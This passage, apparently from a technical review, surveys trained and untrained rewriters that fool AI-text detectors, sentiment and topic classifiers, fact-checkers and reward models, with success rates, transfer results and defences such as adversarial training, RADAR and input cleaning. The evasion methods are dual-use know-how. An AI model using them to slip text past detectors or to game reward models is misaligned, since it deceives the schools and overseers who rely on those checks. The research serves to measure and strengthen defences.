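In Wang and colleagues' results, plain paraphrases fooled the MAGE detector 3.0% of the time, and DEPO's single rewrites did so 72.5% of the time. Under the formula, 43 plain paraphrases would give a 73% chance of at least one success. At the threshold with a 1% false positive rate, plain paraphrases succeeded 27.6% of the time and DEPO's rewrites 95.7%, so ten paraphrases would match DEPO. Training DEPO took 24,000 scored rewrites, so selecting from plain paraphrases would use fewer queries than training for up to about 560 texts in the first case and 2,400 in the second.

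Real rewrites aren't independent, so these estimates overstate how much selection helps. If the 3.0% came from a few easy texts that always succeed, sampling more rewrites of the other texts would achieve nothing. Even with 48 attempts per sentence, Roth and colleagues' untrained paraphraser succeeded little more than a third as often as the trained one on film reviews. Sampling alone rarely finds successful rewrites of hard texts, so training has to make them more likely.

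Selection has one protection that training lacks. Every candidate is an ordinary output of the paraphraser, and choosing the best of $N$ can move the distribution only a limited distance from where it started:

$$\mathrm{KL}\le\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}$$

With 43 candidates, the limit is about 2.8, regardless of the classifier's weaknesses. The selected rewrite can still change the meaning, so selection requires the same similarity checks as training.

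Picking the best of several samples also benefits more from a better reward model than PPO training does. Ivison and colleagues sampled 16 answers from their chat model before PPO training and kept the one their reward model scored highest. This raised the average score on tasks with long answers by 5.8 points with a 13-billion-parameter reward model and by 10.3 with a 70-billion-parameter one. When they trained with PPO instead, switching to the larger reward model raised the average over all tasks by only 0.6 points. The two sets of tasks differ, but the results suggest that training captures only part of the benefit of a better reward model.

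Other methods use the classifier while generating each text or don't use it at all. *Adversarial Paraphrasing* (2025) uses a detector to choose among candidate texts, without training the paraphraser, and evades detectors more successfully than simple or repeated paraphrasing. *Base Models Look Human To AI Detectors* (2026) trains its paraphraser only by supervised fine-tuning, on 11,757 pairs, and then applies it several times in a row. Prompting a larger model can also work. In Loiseau and colleagues' tests, a one-sentence instruction to GPT-3.5 to obscure the author's style brought average attribution accuracy down to 41.9%, which was better than PPO's 46.1% but much worse than DPO's 21.9%. In David and Gervais' experiments, all their GRPO-trained rewriters evaded detectors more often than Dipper, a general-purpose paraphraser.

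The most elaborate untrained method appears in *Agentic Adversarial Rewriting Exposes Architectural Vulnerabilities in Black-Box NLP Pipelines* (Bethany, Choo and colleagues, 2026), which attacked four fact-checking systems that look up evidence and return only "true" or "false". One GPT-4o agent rewrites a claim. If the attempt fails, a second agent reads the results and changes the first agent's instructions, for up to ten attempts. A rewrite counts only if it passes two similarity thresholds and separate checks of its meaning and fluency.

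| Fact-checking system | Fixed instructions | Revised instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 14.55% | 19.95% |
| ICL | 20.11% | 30.35% |
| Verifact | 35.92% | 40.34% |
| ClaimBuster, an older system | 95.02% | 97.02% |

Most of the success came from repeated rewriting with fixed instructions, which is close to plain selection. Revising the instructions added 2 to 10 points. With revision, the method reached 60% to 75% of its final success within four attempts.

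Bethany and colleagues give two reasons for not using PPO. The first is that yes-or-no feedback is too sparse to learn from within ten queries. That is true for a single claim, but a trainer can pool queries across claims, and their 500 test claims allowed up to 5,000 queries per system. The second is that reinforcement learning needs successful examples to start from, and the attack is meant to find those examples. But PPO can learn without a prepared set if some of its own samples succeed, and the fixed-instruction results show that many would.

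Their method costs $0.30 to $0.50 per claim. Nicks and colleagues spent a few hundred dollars on data and DPO training, and the trained model needed no further queries. The tasks are too different for an exact comparison, but at those prices training pays for itself after roughly a thousand texts.

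## Do the rewrites keep their meaning and fool other classifiers?

A success rate measures how often rewrites fool the classifier and pass the study's automatic tests. Two studies also asked people whether successful rewrites still deserved their original labels, and they judged that many did not.

### What readers found

Roth and colleagues had three annotators judge, from an investor's point of view, whether rewrites of 41 financial news sentences kept the sentiment of the originals. The majority decided each case. The annotators were co-authors, but they didn't know which method had produced which text. They judged that the trained rewriter kept the sentiment 59% of the time and a word-level search attack kept it 50% of the time. The untrained paraphraser kept it in all 18 sentences where it fooled the classifier.

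The trained rewriter's texts had passed the automatic tests for contradiction, similarity and grammar, so those tests missed a change of label in about two cases out of five. In one rewrite, a company that "will reduce a maximum of ten jobs" became one that "has succeeded in reducing" them. An investor could fairly read that as better news, in which case the classifier's new label is correct.

The simplest way to discount a success rate is to multiply it by the share of rewrites that kept their label. The discount applies to the success rate of about 80% from the run with mildly diverse beam search, not to the best run's 88.1%, because the annotators saw rewrites from the former.

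| Method | Success rate | Label kept | Discounted success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained paraphraser | 13% | 100% | 13% |
| Word-level search | 91% | 50% | 46% |
| Trained rewriter | 80% | 59% | 47% |

Before the discount, the trained rewriter succeeds six times as often as the untrained one. After the discount, it succeeds less than four times as often and is level with the search. The calculation assumes that the attacker sends one successful rewrite picked at random. However, the trained rewriter usually produces several, and an attacker who reads them can pick one that keeps the label, so a careful attacker's true success rate is between 47% and 80%. The search returns only one text per sentence, so it gives the attacker no such choice. With 41 sentences, the nine-point gap between the trained rewriter and the search could also be due to chance.

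The same study did not have people check the rewrites behind its 95.8% success rate on question types. One of the successes it prints changes "Where does one find Rider College?" to "How does one find Rider College?" The first question is about a place and the second is about a method, so the correct label has probably changed. The classifier's new answer, "abbreviation", is wrong for both questions, but the rewrite was supposed to keep the correct label the same.

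Kassem and Saad ran a similar check on film reviews. Three annotators voted on 100 successful rewrites, 36 of them from TPRL, the rewriter Kassem and Saad trained with PPO. The others came from SCPN, which rephrases a sentence to fit a grammatical template, and StyleAdv, which imitates styles such as Shakespeare's. The table also gives two automatic measures for the same dataset, each as a range over five target classifiers. Mutual implication is the average probability that each text entails the other.

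| Method | Label kept | Mutual implication | Embedding similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPRL | 72% | 0.85–0.90 | 0.58–0.73 |
| SCPN | 51.5% | 0.70–0.73 | 0.72–0.73 |
| StyleAdv | 32.2% | 0.50–0.57 | 0.73–0.76 |

Mutual implication ranks the methods in the same order as the annotators did, but embedding similarity gives the highest score to the method they ranked last. StyleAdv's high embedding similarity means little, because StyleAdv used the same embedding model to choose among its successful candidates. TPRL had a similar advantage on mutual implication, which made up half of its reward, but the annotators' votes support that result.

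But 28% of TPRL's rewrites lost their label despite high mutual implication. With 36 rewrites, the 72% that kept their label has a margin of error of about 15 points either way. TPRL's lead over StyleAdv is too large to be chance, but its lead over SCPN might be due to chance. The check also leaves out the untrained paraphraser, so it doesn't show how much meaning was lost in the PPO stage.

### How the threshold changes the verdict

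For detectors of AI-written text, the result also depends on the threshold for flagging a text. Ranganath and Ramesh report that four detectors catch an average of 2.4% of the StealthRL rewriter's texts at a 1% false positive rate. The table shows the share each detector catches at that threshold and at a looser one.

| Detector | Original, 1% | Rewritten, 1% | Original, 5% | Rewritten, 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
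| RoBERTa (used in training) | 20.3% | 0.2% | 39.7% | 2.2% |
| Fast-DetectGPT (used in training) | 38.8% | 0.2% | 45.1% | 0.3% |
| Binoculars (held out) | 36.7% | 0.2% | 48.1% | 0.5% |
| MAGE (held out) | 84.3% | 8.9% | 93.4% | 27.2% |
| Mean | 45.0% | 2.4% | 56.6% | 7.6% |

Three of the four detectors miss most of the original AI texts at the strict threshold, so evading them there is a modest achievement. MAGE is the harder test, catching 8.9% of the rewrites at the strict threshold and three times as many at a looser threshold that wrongly flags up to 5% of human texts.

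The average hardly changed when Ranganath and Ramesh generated the rewrites twice more with different random seeds. But those repeats used the same trained model, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs.

Wang and colleagues, who developed DEPO, retested StealthRL against the MAGE detector on 1,600 texts. They measured success at a threshold of 0.5 and at a 1% false positive rate.

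| Rewriter | Success at 0.5 | Success at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Plain paraphrase | 0.030 | 0.276 |
| AuthorMist | 0.059 | 0.321 |
| Adversarial Paraphrasing | 0.094 | 0.489 |
| StealthRL | 0.021 | 0.789 |
| DEPO | 0.725 | 0.957 |

StealthRL does worse than plain paraphrasing in the first column and far better in the second. Both results can hold because the strict threshold is very high. The detector gave StealthRL's rewrites an average AI probability of 0.955, yet 78.9% of them fell below the strict threshold. Even if all the others scored 1, the threshold would have to be at least 0.94 for the average to be that high. Most of the rewrites therefore get a high AI probability, but not one high enough to be flagged at the strict threshold.

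Which column matters depends on how the classifier is used. A website that hides posts scoring above 0.5 would catch 98% of StealthRL's rewrites but have more false positives. A school that accepts only 1% false positives would catch 21%. DEPO does well in both columns because its training pushed many texts below 0.5.

### StealthRL's loss of meaning

The rewriter's entailment score of 0.316 suggested that it often loses content. Ranganath and Ramesh also had a language model rate how similar the rewrites were to their sources, and the average was 2.64 out of 5. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, a different language model gave 2.94. On both scales, a 3 means important details differ and a 2 means most of the meaning is lost. The examples Ranganath and Ramesh print keep nearly all of the source content, so they are probably better than the typical rewrite.

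StealthRL's BERTScore was 0.868 in the original study but 0.613 in the retest. A difference in the scoring model can explain only part of this gap, because plain paraphrases scored only 0.07 lower in the retest. The cause of the rest is unclear. The retest may have run the rewriter with settings that made it cut texts short, but its AUROCs for Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT were within about 0.01 of the original ones, which suggests that the rewriter was behaving much as before.

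Neither study asked people to rate the rewrites, and language models can give higher ratings than people do. Nicks and colleagues found that GPT-4 preferred the writing of a model trained to evade a detector over the original model's 52% of the time. When they showed people 182 pairs of texts, 61% of the votes went to the original model. The two comparisons used models trained against different detectors, and both concerned writing quality, not faithfulness to a source, but they are still a reason not to rely on a language model's rating alone.

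### Training on one detector, testing on another

A rewriter trained against one detector is more useful to an attacker if it also fools detectors it wasn't trained against. Nicks and colleagues tested this by training a model against each of six detectors and measuring it on all six. Rows show the detector used in training, columns show the detector used in testing, and each cell is an AUROC. The last column gives the average change on the five detectors not used in training.

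| Trained against | RoBERTa-large | RoBERTa-base | Log-probability | Log-rank | DetectGPT | DetectLLM | Mean change on the other five |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No detector | 0.84 | 0.78 | 0.69 | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.82 | – |
| RoBERTa-large | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.83 | −0.08 |
| RoBERTa-base | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.83 | −0.07 |
| Log-probability | 0.86 | 0.78 | 0.32 | 0.42 | 0.70 | 0.77 | −0.09 |
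| Log-rank | 0.58 | 0.47 | 0.55 | 0.61 | 0.81 | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| DetectGPT | 0.87 | 0.79 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 0.47 | 0.54 | −0.11 |
| DetectLLM | 0.89 | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.61 | −0.08 |

Transfer is strongest between detectors that work alike. The two RoBERTa classifiers learned from labelled examples, and training a rewriter against either one helps its text evade both. The same is true of DetectGPT and DetectLLM, which both make small changes to a text and measure the effect on a language model's scores. Training against a detector in one pair does not help against the other pair, and training against DetectLLM made the text slightly easier for RoBERTa-large to catch.

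Log-rank is the exception. It measures how high each word ranks among a language model's predictions, which is very different from RoBERTa's method. Yet training against log-rank lowered RoBERTa-large's AUROC to 0.58, further than training against RoBERTa-large itself did. The rewriter trained against log-rank also drifted further from ordinary text, with a perplexity of 9.7 compared with 9.0, which may explain some of its success.

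Nicks and colleagues conclude that training against a hard-to-fool detector transfers best, because such a detector relies on features that any accurate detector would use. They base this on the median AUROC over all six detectors, including the one used in training, and they set DetectGPT aside as an outlier. The averages in the last column don't support their conclusion, because training against the log-probability detector, which was the easiest to fool, transferred slightly better than training against either RoBERTa classifier.

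Results on commercial detectors were less consistent. The model trained against RoBERTa-large lowered Originality's AUROC from 0.99 to 0.69 and Winston's from 0.53 to 0.46, but GPTZero's rose from 0.57 to 0.63 and Sapling's barely changed. The average fall across the four is 0.075, half the 0.15 given in the paper's introduction. Most of that fall comes from Originality, whose maker says it also uses a model like RoBERTa.

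StealthRL's transfer to its two held-out detectors fits the same pattern. Binoculars scores a text by how predictable it is to language models, as does Fast-DetectGPT, which was part of the reward. Both detectors' AUROCs fell sharply, to 0.055 and 0.089. MAGE, the other held-out detector, is a trained classifier, and its AUROC fell only from 0.983 to 0.891. In the retest by Wang and colleagues, RADAR caught more of StealthRL's rewrites (99%) than of the original texts (72%), possibly because its makers had trained it to resist paraphrasing.

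### How much of the transfer is just paraphrasing?

Any paraphrase disturbs the traces that detectors look for, so measuring transfer fairly requires a comparison with plain paraphrases, which Wang and colleagues provide. The table shows the share of MAGE benchmark texts that passed each detector when only the MAGE detector had supplied the reward. The threshold is 0.5 for the first three detectors. For the other two, it is the value that best separated AI from human texts in a sample.

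| Detector | Original | Plain paraphrase | DEPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (training target) | 1% | 3% | 73% |
| RoBERTa | 32% | 47% | 58% |
| RADAR | 28% | 26% | 36% |
| Binoculars | 47% | 74% | 92% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 53% | 74% | 91% |

On RoBERTa, Binoculars and Fast-DetectGPT, plain paraphrasing accounts for more than half of DEPO's gain. Training adds 11 to 18 points, compared with 70 on the detector it targeted. Most of what the rewriter learned was therefore specific to that detector.

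The rewriting skill carried over better to new kinds of text. Wang and colleagues also ran the same rewriter on M4 and RAID, two benchmarks that mix many subjects and text generators, and on a collection of academic peer reviews. Each cell gives the share of texts that passed before and after rewriting.

| Detector | M4 | RAID | Peer reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGE (training target) | 2% → 70% | 0% → 86% | 9% → 94% |
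| RADAR | 36% → 51% | 10% → 65% | 10% → 84% |
| Binoculars | 93% → 95% | 6% → 85% | 61% → 95% |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 74% → 93% | 3% → 78% | 39% → 78% |

The figure of 95% for Binoculars on M4 looks impressive until one sees that 93% passed without any rewriting.

Wang and colleagues also trained a RoBERTa detector on peer reviews from 2017 to 2019 and tested it on reviews from the next three years. DEPO raised the share of rewrites that passed as human from 3% to 41%, but the AUROC stayed at about 0.99. The detector still ranked nearly all the rewrites as more machine-like than the human reviews, so the rewrites passed only because the threshold was poorly set. At an AUROC of 0.99, a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of human reviews would catch at least 80% of the rewrites.

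### Changing the training target

Wang and colleagues trained a second DEPO rewriter on RAID texts, with RADAR as the target, to see how much the choice of detector matters. On RAID texts, success against RADAR was 0.95 for this rewriter and 0.65 for the one trained on MAGE. Success against the MAGE detector was 0.19 for the new rewriter and 0.86 for the one trained on MAGE.

The RADAR comparison needs a correction because the two rewriters were tested on different samples of RAID. In one sample, 10% of the original texts already passed RADAR, and in the other 44% did. If those texts still pass after rewriting, the MAGE-trained rewriter got about 61% of the remaining texts past RADAR and the RADAR-trained one got about 91% past, so the RADAR-trained rewriter keeps its advantage. The MAGE figures need no correction because almost none of the original texts in either sample passed that detector.

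Wang and colleagues infer that the target detector affects a rewriter more than its training texts do. That is plausible, but the rewriters they compared differed in both. Training a rewriter on MAGE texts with RADAR as the target would separate the two effects.

The transfer is also uneven. Rewriters trained against MAGE fool RADAR fairly often, but those trained against RADAR seldom fool MAGE. The detectors probably share only some features, because otherwise fooling either one should fool the other. MAGE probably also uses cues that RADAR ignores, so training against RADAR doesn't teach a rewriter to remove them. Success rates alone can't identify those cues. Researchers could look for them by undoing one kind of change at a time, such as restoring the original punctuation or sentence order, and checking which detectors then classify the text correctly again.

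### What a fair study would report

The most informative single number would be the share of source texts for which one rewrite, chosen without human help, both fools the classifier and passes a check by human readers. For sentiment or topic, readers should judge whether the original label still holds. For AI detection, they should instead check whether the rewrite adds, drops or changes any claims, because the "AI-written" label holds for any machine rewrite of machine text. Measuring a rate near 60% to within five percentage points takes about 370 rewrites, each of a different source text, roughly ten times as many as Kassem and Saad checked for TPRL.

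Each detector's results should cover the original texts, plain paraphrases and trained rewrites of the same sources. Success rates can depend heavily on the sample. Wang and colleagues report that, with the same prompt and threshold, DEPO fooled RoBERTa on 58% of their 1,600 MAGE texts but on 84% of a 640-text subset. Studies should report success rates at the detector's default threshold and at fixed false positive rates, along with an AUROC that shows whether it is above or below 0.5. Wang and colleagues report only the AUROC's distance from 0.5, which is the same for 0.05 and 0.95.

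A test of transfer should include at least one held-out detector that works on a different principle from the detectors used in the reward. Training several rewriters with each method, using different random seeds, would show whether the gap between two methods is larger than the gap between two runs of the same method.

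## Can the rewriter be used to make the classifier stronger?

Each successful rewrite is an example of a mistake that a classifier's developers can try to correct. Ranganath and Ramesh, whose rewriter evaded most of the detectors they tested, list adversarial training among the necessary next steps. It has five steps:

1. Train a rewriter against the classifier and use it to rewrite the training texts.
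2. Discard the rewrites whose meaning has changed.
3. Add the rest to the training set, each with the true label of its source.
4. Retrain the classifier on the larger set.
5. Train a new rewriter against the retrained classifier and measure how often it succeeds.

The second step keeps the labels correct. If a rewriter has turned a hostile review into a mild one, adding it as "negative" trains the classifier on a wrong label. Detectors of AI-written text need this step less, because a machine's rewrite of machine text is still AI-written even if its meaning has changed. *Towards Fine-grained and Robust Detection of Human-AI Co-authorship* (2026) uses similar reasoning for a detector with four classes of AI involvement. It adds paraphrases to the training data and treats paraphrasing as a later change that doesn't affect how the text was originally written.

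The fifth step is easy to skip, but without it the test covers only known weaknesses. Suppose a rewriter has learned to replace "decreased" with "were limited". Retraining teaches the classifier to recognize that phrase, so the old rewriter starts to fail, but a new rewriter may soon find another phrase that works. Search attacks such as TextFooler avoid this problem because they query the current classifier for every text.

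### TPRL's gains on four tasks

Kassem and Saad carried out the first four steps with TPRL, their PPO-trained rewriter, on sentiment analysis, news topics, hate speech and offensive language. They discarded rewrites with a mutual implication score below 0.5 and retrained each classifier from scratch. On average, they added only 359 rewrites to a set of 6,920 film reviews and 3,825 to a set of 120,000 news items. The table shows accuracy on the ordinary test sets, averaged over five classifiers (three for hate speech).

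| Dataset | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, two labels | 93.1% | 93.7% |
| Film reviews, five labels | 55.7% | 56.2% |
| News topics | 94.0% | 94.2% |
| Hate speech | 91.3% | 92.3% |
| Offensive language | 84.9% | 85.2% |

Accuracy rose in 19 of 23 cases, by half a point on average. Any one of these gains could be noise between training runs, but together they suggest that the rewrites at least did not reduce ordinary accuracy.

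On TPRL's adversarial test set, retraining raised average accuracy from 37.7% to 45.4%. The gain ranged from 2.9 points for BERT-large to 13.2 for DeBERTa-v3-large. The retrained classifiers still got more than half of these texts wrong on average. Some of those errors may be due to wrong labels, because more than a quarter of the film-review rewrites that annotators checked no longer matched their original label. The main results stop at the fourth step, so they don't show how the retrained classifiers would do against a new rewriter.

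Bad labels may explain why training on rewrites from the two rival attacks, StyleAdv and SCPN, hurt RoBERTa-large's accuracy on ordinary two-label reviews. Training on StyleAdv's rewrites raised accuracy on StyleAdv's own adversarial texts from 30.9% to 52.2%, a much larger gain than TPRL's, but lowered accuracy on the ordinary reviews from 93.73% to 49.91%. Only about a third of StyleAdv's rewrites had kept their label in the human check, so many of the added labels were probably wrong. Training on SCPN's rewrites gave the same 49.91%, which suggests that both classifiers gave every review the same label.

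Training a classifier on the output of the paraphraser without its PPO stage raised accuracy on that paraphraser's own test texts by only 0.6 points on average. TPRL's rewrites, by contrast, often helped classifiers other than the one they were written to fool. On two-label reviews, accuracy rose in 14 of the 17 cases where the rewriter had trained against a different classifier. BERT-large reached 93.2% accuracy with rewrites written to fool RoBERTa-base, and 92.6% with rewrites written to fool BERT-large itself.

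### RADAR: training both sides together

Hu, Chen and Ho (2023), in *RADAR*, repeat the cycle throughout training instead of running it once. Their paraphraser, based on T5-large, rewrites AI text, and their detector, based on RoBERTa-large, tries to recognise it. PPO updates the paraphraser, with the detector's probability that the text is human as the reward. The detector then trains on human texts $x_h$, original AI texts $x_m$ and the new paraphrases $x_p$, with the loss

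$$\mathcal{L}=-\mathbb{E}\big[\log D(x_h)\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x_m))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log(1-D(x_p))\big]$$

where $D$ is the detector's probability that a text is human. Each human text comes with two AI texts, so a $\lambda$ of 0.5 gives the two classes equal weight. The two models take turns until the detector's AUROC on validation texts stops improving. The reward has no similarity term, but a paraphrase that loses content still has the correct label for the detector.

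The table compares RADAR with three existing detectors. Each figure is an AUROC averaged over eight text generators and four datasets.

| Detector | Original AI text | RADAR's own paraphraser | GPT-3.5 paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 0.856 | 0.922 | 0.857 |
| OpenAI's RoBERTa classifier | 0.900 | 0.806 | 0.627 |
| Entropy | 0.472 | 0.820 | 0.651 |
| Log-rank | 0.904 | 0.209 | 0.426 |

RADAR's AUROC on GPT-3.5 paraphrases was no lower than on the original text, even though it had never trained on them. But its AUROC on unparaphrased text was about 0.05 below the best detector's. That gap may be partly due to tuning. With one generator, raising $\lambda$ from 0.5 to 0.6 improved AUROC on original text from 0.906 to 0.937 and on GPT-3.5 paraphrases from 0.892 to 0.920.

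RADAR later caught nearly all of the StealthRL rewriter's texts but few from the DEPO rewriter that Wang and colleagues trained against it. DEPO probably succeeded because RADAR was trained against successive versions of a single paraphraser, which left weaknesses that a different rewriter could exploit.

RADAR also needs a lot of data. Hu and colleagues used 160,000 human documents. When Duan, Zhou and Li (2026) trained RADAR on only dozens of examples in *Fight Poison with Poison*, its accuracy was 60% to 70% on unaltered text and close to chance on text rewritten to sound human. Their own method, REACT, is designed for small datasets. It shows a language model the most human-like and most machine-like passages collected so far, asks for a more human-sounding rewrite, and trains the detector on the result. Four attacks succeeded against REACT 10.0% of the time on average, 3.7 percentage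 points less than against earlier detectors.

### Retraining an authorship attacker

In authorship disguise, the attacker owns the classifier and can also retrain it. Loiseau and colleagues tested this on IMDb reviews by 10 authors. They assumed the attacker knows which rewriter the authors used and can run it on known samples of their writing. They trained one new attribution classifier only on rewritten texts and another on an equal mix of rewritten and original texts.

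Retraining restored the classifier's accuracy against the two methods that edit individual words (synonym replacement and an earlier system called ALISON). It was less effective against the methods that generate new text. The classifier trained on the mix did regain accuracy against GPT-3.5 and TAROT's DPO version, but neither kind of retraining restored accuracy against the simplifier or the PPO version.

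Loiseau and colleagues take this as a sign that generated rewrites resist such attackers, but PPO's resistance means little because the original classifier already identified the author of most of its rewrites, leaving little accuracy to restore. DPO had hidden authors best, but it was one of the two generation methods that the mix helped against. The main result reported for a privacy tool should therefore be the classifier's accuracy after retraining.

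The rewritten reviews were also useful for training a different classifier, one that predicts sentiment. Sentiment classifiers trained on the rewrites were more accurate than one trained and tested on the originals, and the rewrites from TAROT's two versions gave the best results.

### Style that survives optimisation

Rivera Soto, Chen and Andrews (2025) argue in *Attacks on Machine-Text Detectors Retain Stylistic Fingerprints* that models optimised to fool detectors keep a recognisable style. They are responding to suggestions, prompted by the success of so many attacks, that AI text cannot be detected reliably. Their evidence comes from StyleDetect, which uses an embedding model of writing style, like the LUAR model in TAROT's reward. StyleDetect scores a new text by how closely its style matches that of 100 examples of machine text.

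They trained three language models with DPO to write Reddit comments that a chosen detector would score as human. The table shows AUROC averaged over the three models.

| Detector used in training | Fast-DetectGPT | Binoculars | StyleDetect |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.97 |
| Fast-DetectGPT | 0.35 | 0.34 | 0.96 |
| StyleDetect | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.96 |

StyleDetect has an advantage because its 100 examples came from the same model before DPO training. But a detector that used the same 100 examples to compare content instead of style scored only 0.64 to 0.67. In a later test with a stricter measure, StyleDetect also worked fairly well with examples from a different language model.

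Rivera Soto and colleagues argue that human writing has no single style, so training a model to sound less like a machine gives it no particular style to move towards. The way they built the pairs may matter as much, because both texts in each pair came from the same model and probably shared its style, which left DPO little to learn from. The result in the last row of the table may therefore be due more to a weak attack than to a strong detector.

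Their second attack supports this explanation. It gives a rewriter samples of a real person's writing to imitate. The rewriter first learns to turn machine paraphrases of human texts back into the originals, then trains with DPO against a detector built to recognise the rewriter's output. On single short texts, none of nine detectors, including RADAR and three versions of StyleDetect, did much better than chance. The attack needs writing samples from the target author and takes about ten times as long per text as the DPO-trained model.

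Detection recovers when the detector averages its scores over several texts by the same writer. The next table shows the best detector's result on blog posts by three newer models. The measure is AUROC restricted to false positive rates up to 1%, scaled so that 0.5 is chance.

| Texts per writer | Unaltered AI text | After the style attack |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.59 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| 10 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
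| 25 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The attack lasts longer on the other two kinds of text. With ten texts per writer, the best detector reached only 0.68 on Reddit comments and 0.62 on Amazon reviews.

Averaging works because it shrinks random variation but preserves a consistent difference. Suppose the scores of human and rewritten texts follow bell curves with centres 0.3 standard deviations apart. The AUROC for one text is then about 0.58. Averaging the scores of 25 independent texts makes the gap five times as large relative to the noise, which raises the AUROC to about 0.86. If the writer used the rewriter for only five of the 25, the AUROC falls back to about 0.58.

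This limits the method's use in schools. Rivera Soto and colleagues point out that teachers often have several essays by each student. But a student may have used AI for only one, and averaging can't settle an accusation about a single document. The main tests also used texts of only 32 to 128 tokens.

### Does training against one attack protect against others?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, studied this question in three kinds of model that score texts. Retrievers find passages for a search query, rerankers put them in order, and reward models rate answers during the training of language models. Most of their methods altered training texts and penalised the model whenever an altered version scored higher than the original. The table shows how often two kinds of attack succeeded against a reward model with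 three billion parameters, with the average number of edits in brackets. More edits mean more work for the attacker.

| Extra training | Typos and word changes | Inserted sentence |
|---|---|---|
| None | 93.3% (98) | 2.33% |
| Typos and word changes | 67.0% (256) | 1.79% |
| Inserted sentences | 85.0% (163) | 0.03% |
| Paraphrases | 92.7% (128) | 2.23% |
| Four methods combined | 62.7% (276) | 0.03% |

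Training against one kind of attack often failed to protect against others. In rerankers, training on inserted sentences cut the success rate of sentence insertion from 21.1% to 0.2%, but the success rate of typos and word changes rose slightly, from 94.2% to 96.2%. Combining methods usually gave the broadest protection, with little or no loss of ordinary performance.

Paraphrase training, which teaches a model to give a text and its paraphrase similar scores, was among the weakest methods, so Tamber and colleagues left it out of the combination. The paraphrases came from an ordinary language model and were not meant to fool a classifier. Plain paraphrases also did little for Kassem and Saad's classifiers, so it seems to matter that the rewrites target the classifier's mistakes. Tamber and colleagues didn't test examples from a trained rewriter, which might have worked better.

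They did train new policies against the hardened reward models, much as the fifth step of adversarial training requires. These policies stayed closer to the reference model than those trained against the ordinary reward model. A language-model judge also preferred their answers, by about 46% to 43% with a KL coefficient of 0.01 and 46% to 39% with 0.02; the rest were ties. The gains are small but statistically significant, and suggest that adversarial training can reduce reward hacking.

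### Cleaning the input instead

Developers can also leave the classifier unchanged and put a second model in front of it to undo attacks. In *Don't Retrain, Just Rewrite*, Gupta, Blum and colleagues (2023) trained a T5 model called ATINTER to do this. Its training data pair each altered version that TextFooler produced, including the intermediate ones, with the original text. The data also include unaltered texts that ATINTER must copy exactly.

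Each cell below gives BERT's accuracy on ordinary texts, followed by the share of TextFooler attacks that failed.

| Task | No defence | Adversarial training | ATINTER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews (SST-2) | 92.4% / 4.8% | 88.4% / 5.7% | 92.0% / 24.0% |
| Film reviews (Rotten Tomatoes) | 84.2% / 10.7% | 84.2% / 11.3% | 84.3% / 21.1% |
| Language inference | 83.5% / 1.1% | 80.8% / 2.7% | 83.0% / 16.1% |
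| News topics | 94.9% / 18.2% | 94.1% / 19.1% | 94.7% / 73.0% |

ATINTER beat adversarial training on every task and reduced accuracy on unattacked text by less, although most attacks still succeeded on tasks other than news. It also works with classifiers that a developer can't retrain. The version built for BERT raised the share of failed attacks on RoBERTa from 5.0% to 25.1%. But it is slower, taking 95 milliseconds per text compared with 22 for a defence that retrains the classifier.

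Gupta and colleagues tested only attacks that change words or characters. These attacks often leave odd synonyms or misspellings for ATINTER to repair, but a fluent sentence from a trained rewriter may have no obvious flaws. A developer could train a similar model on rewrites paired with their original texts, but whether it would work against trained rewriters is untested.

The closest evidence comes from Bethany and colleagues, whose attack on fact-checking systems rewrites whole claims. They found four patterns in the successful rewrites, including hedging and added complexity, and countered them by simplifying the text before classification. This cut evasion by up to 65%, but an attacker who can query the whole system could adapt to the simplifier too.

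Cleaning the input suits sentiment or topic classifiers better than detectors of AI text, because a language model that rewrites every input leaves its own traces in human writing. When Hu and colleagues had GPT-3.5 paraphrase human texts, RADAR could still distinguish the results from unaltered human writing, so a detector that receives rewritten inputs could label human writers' work as AI text.
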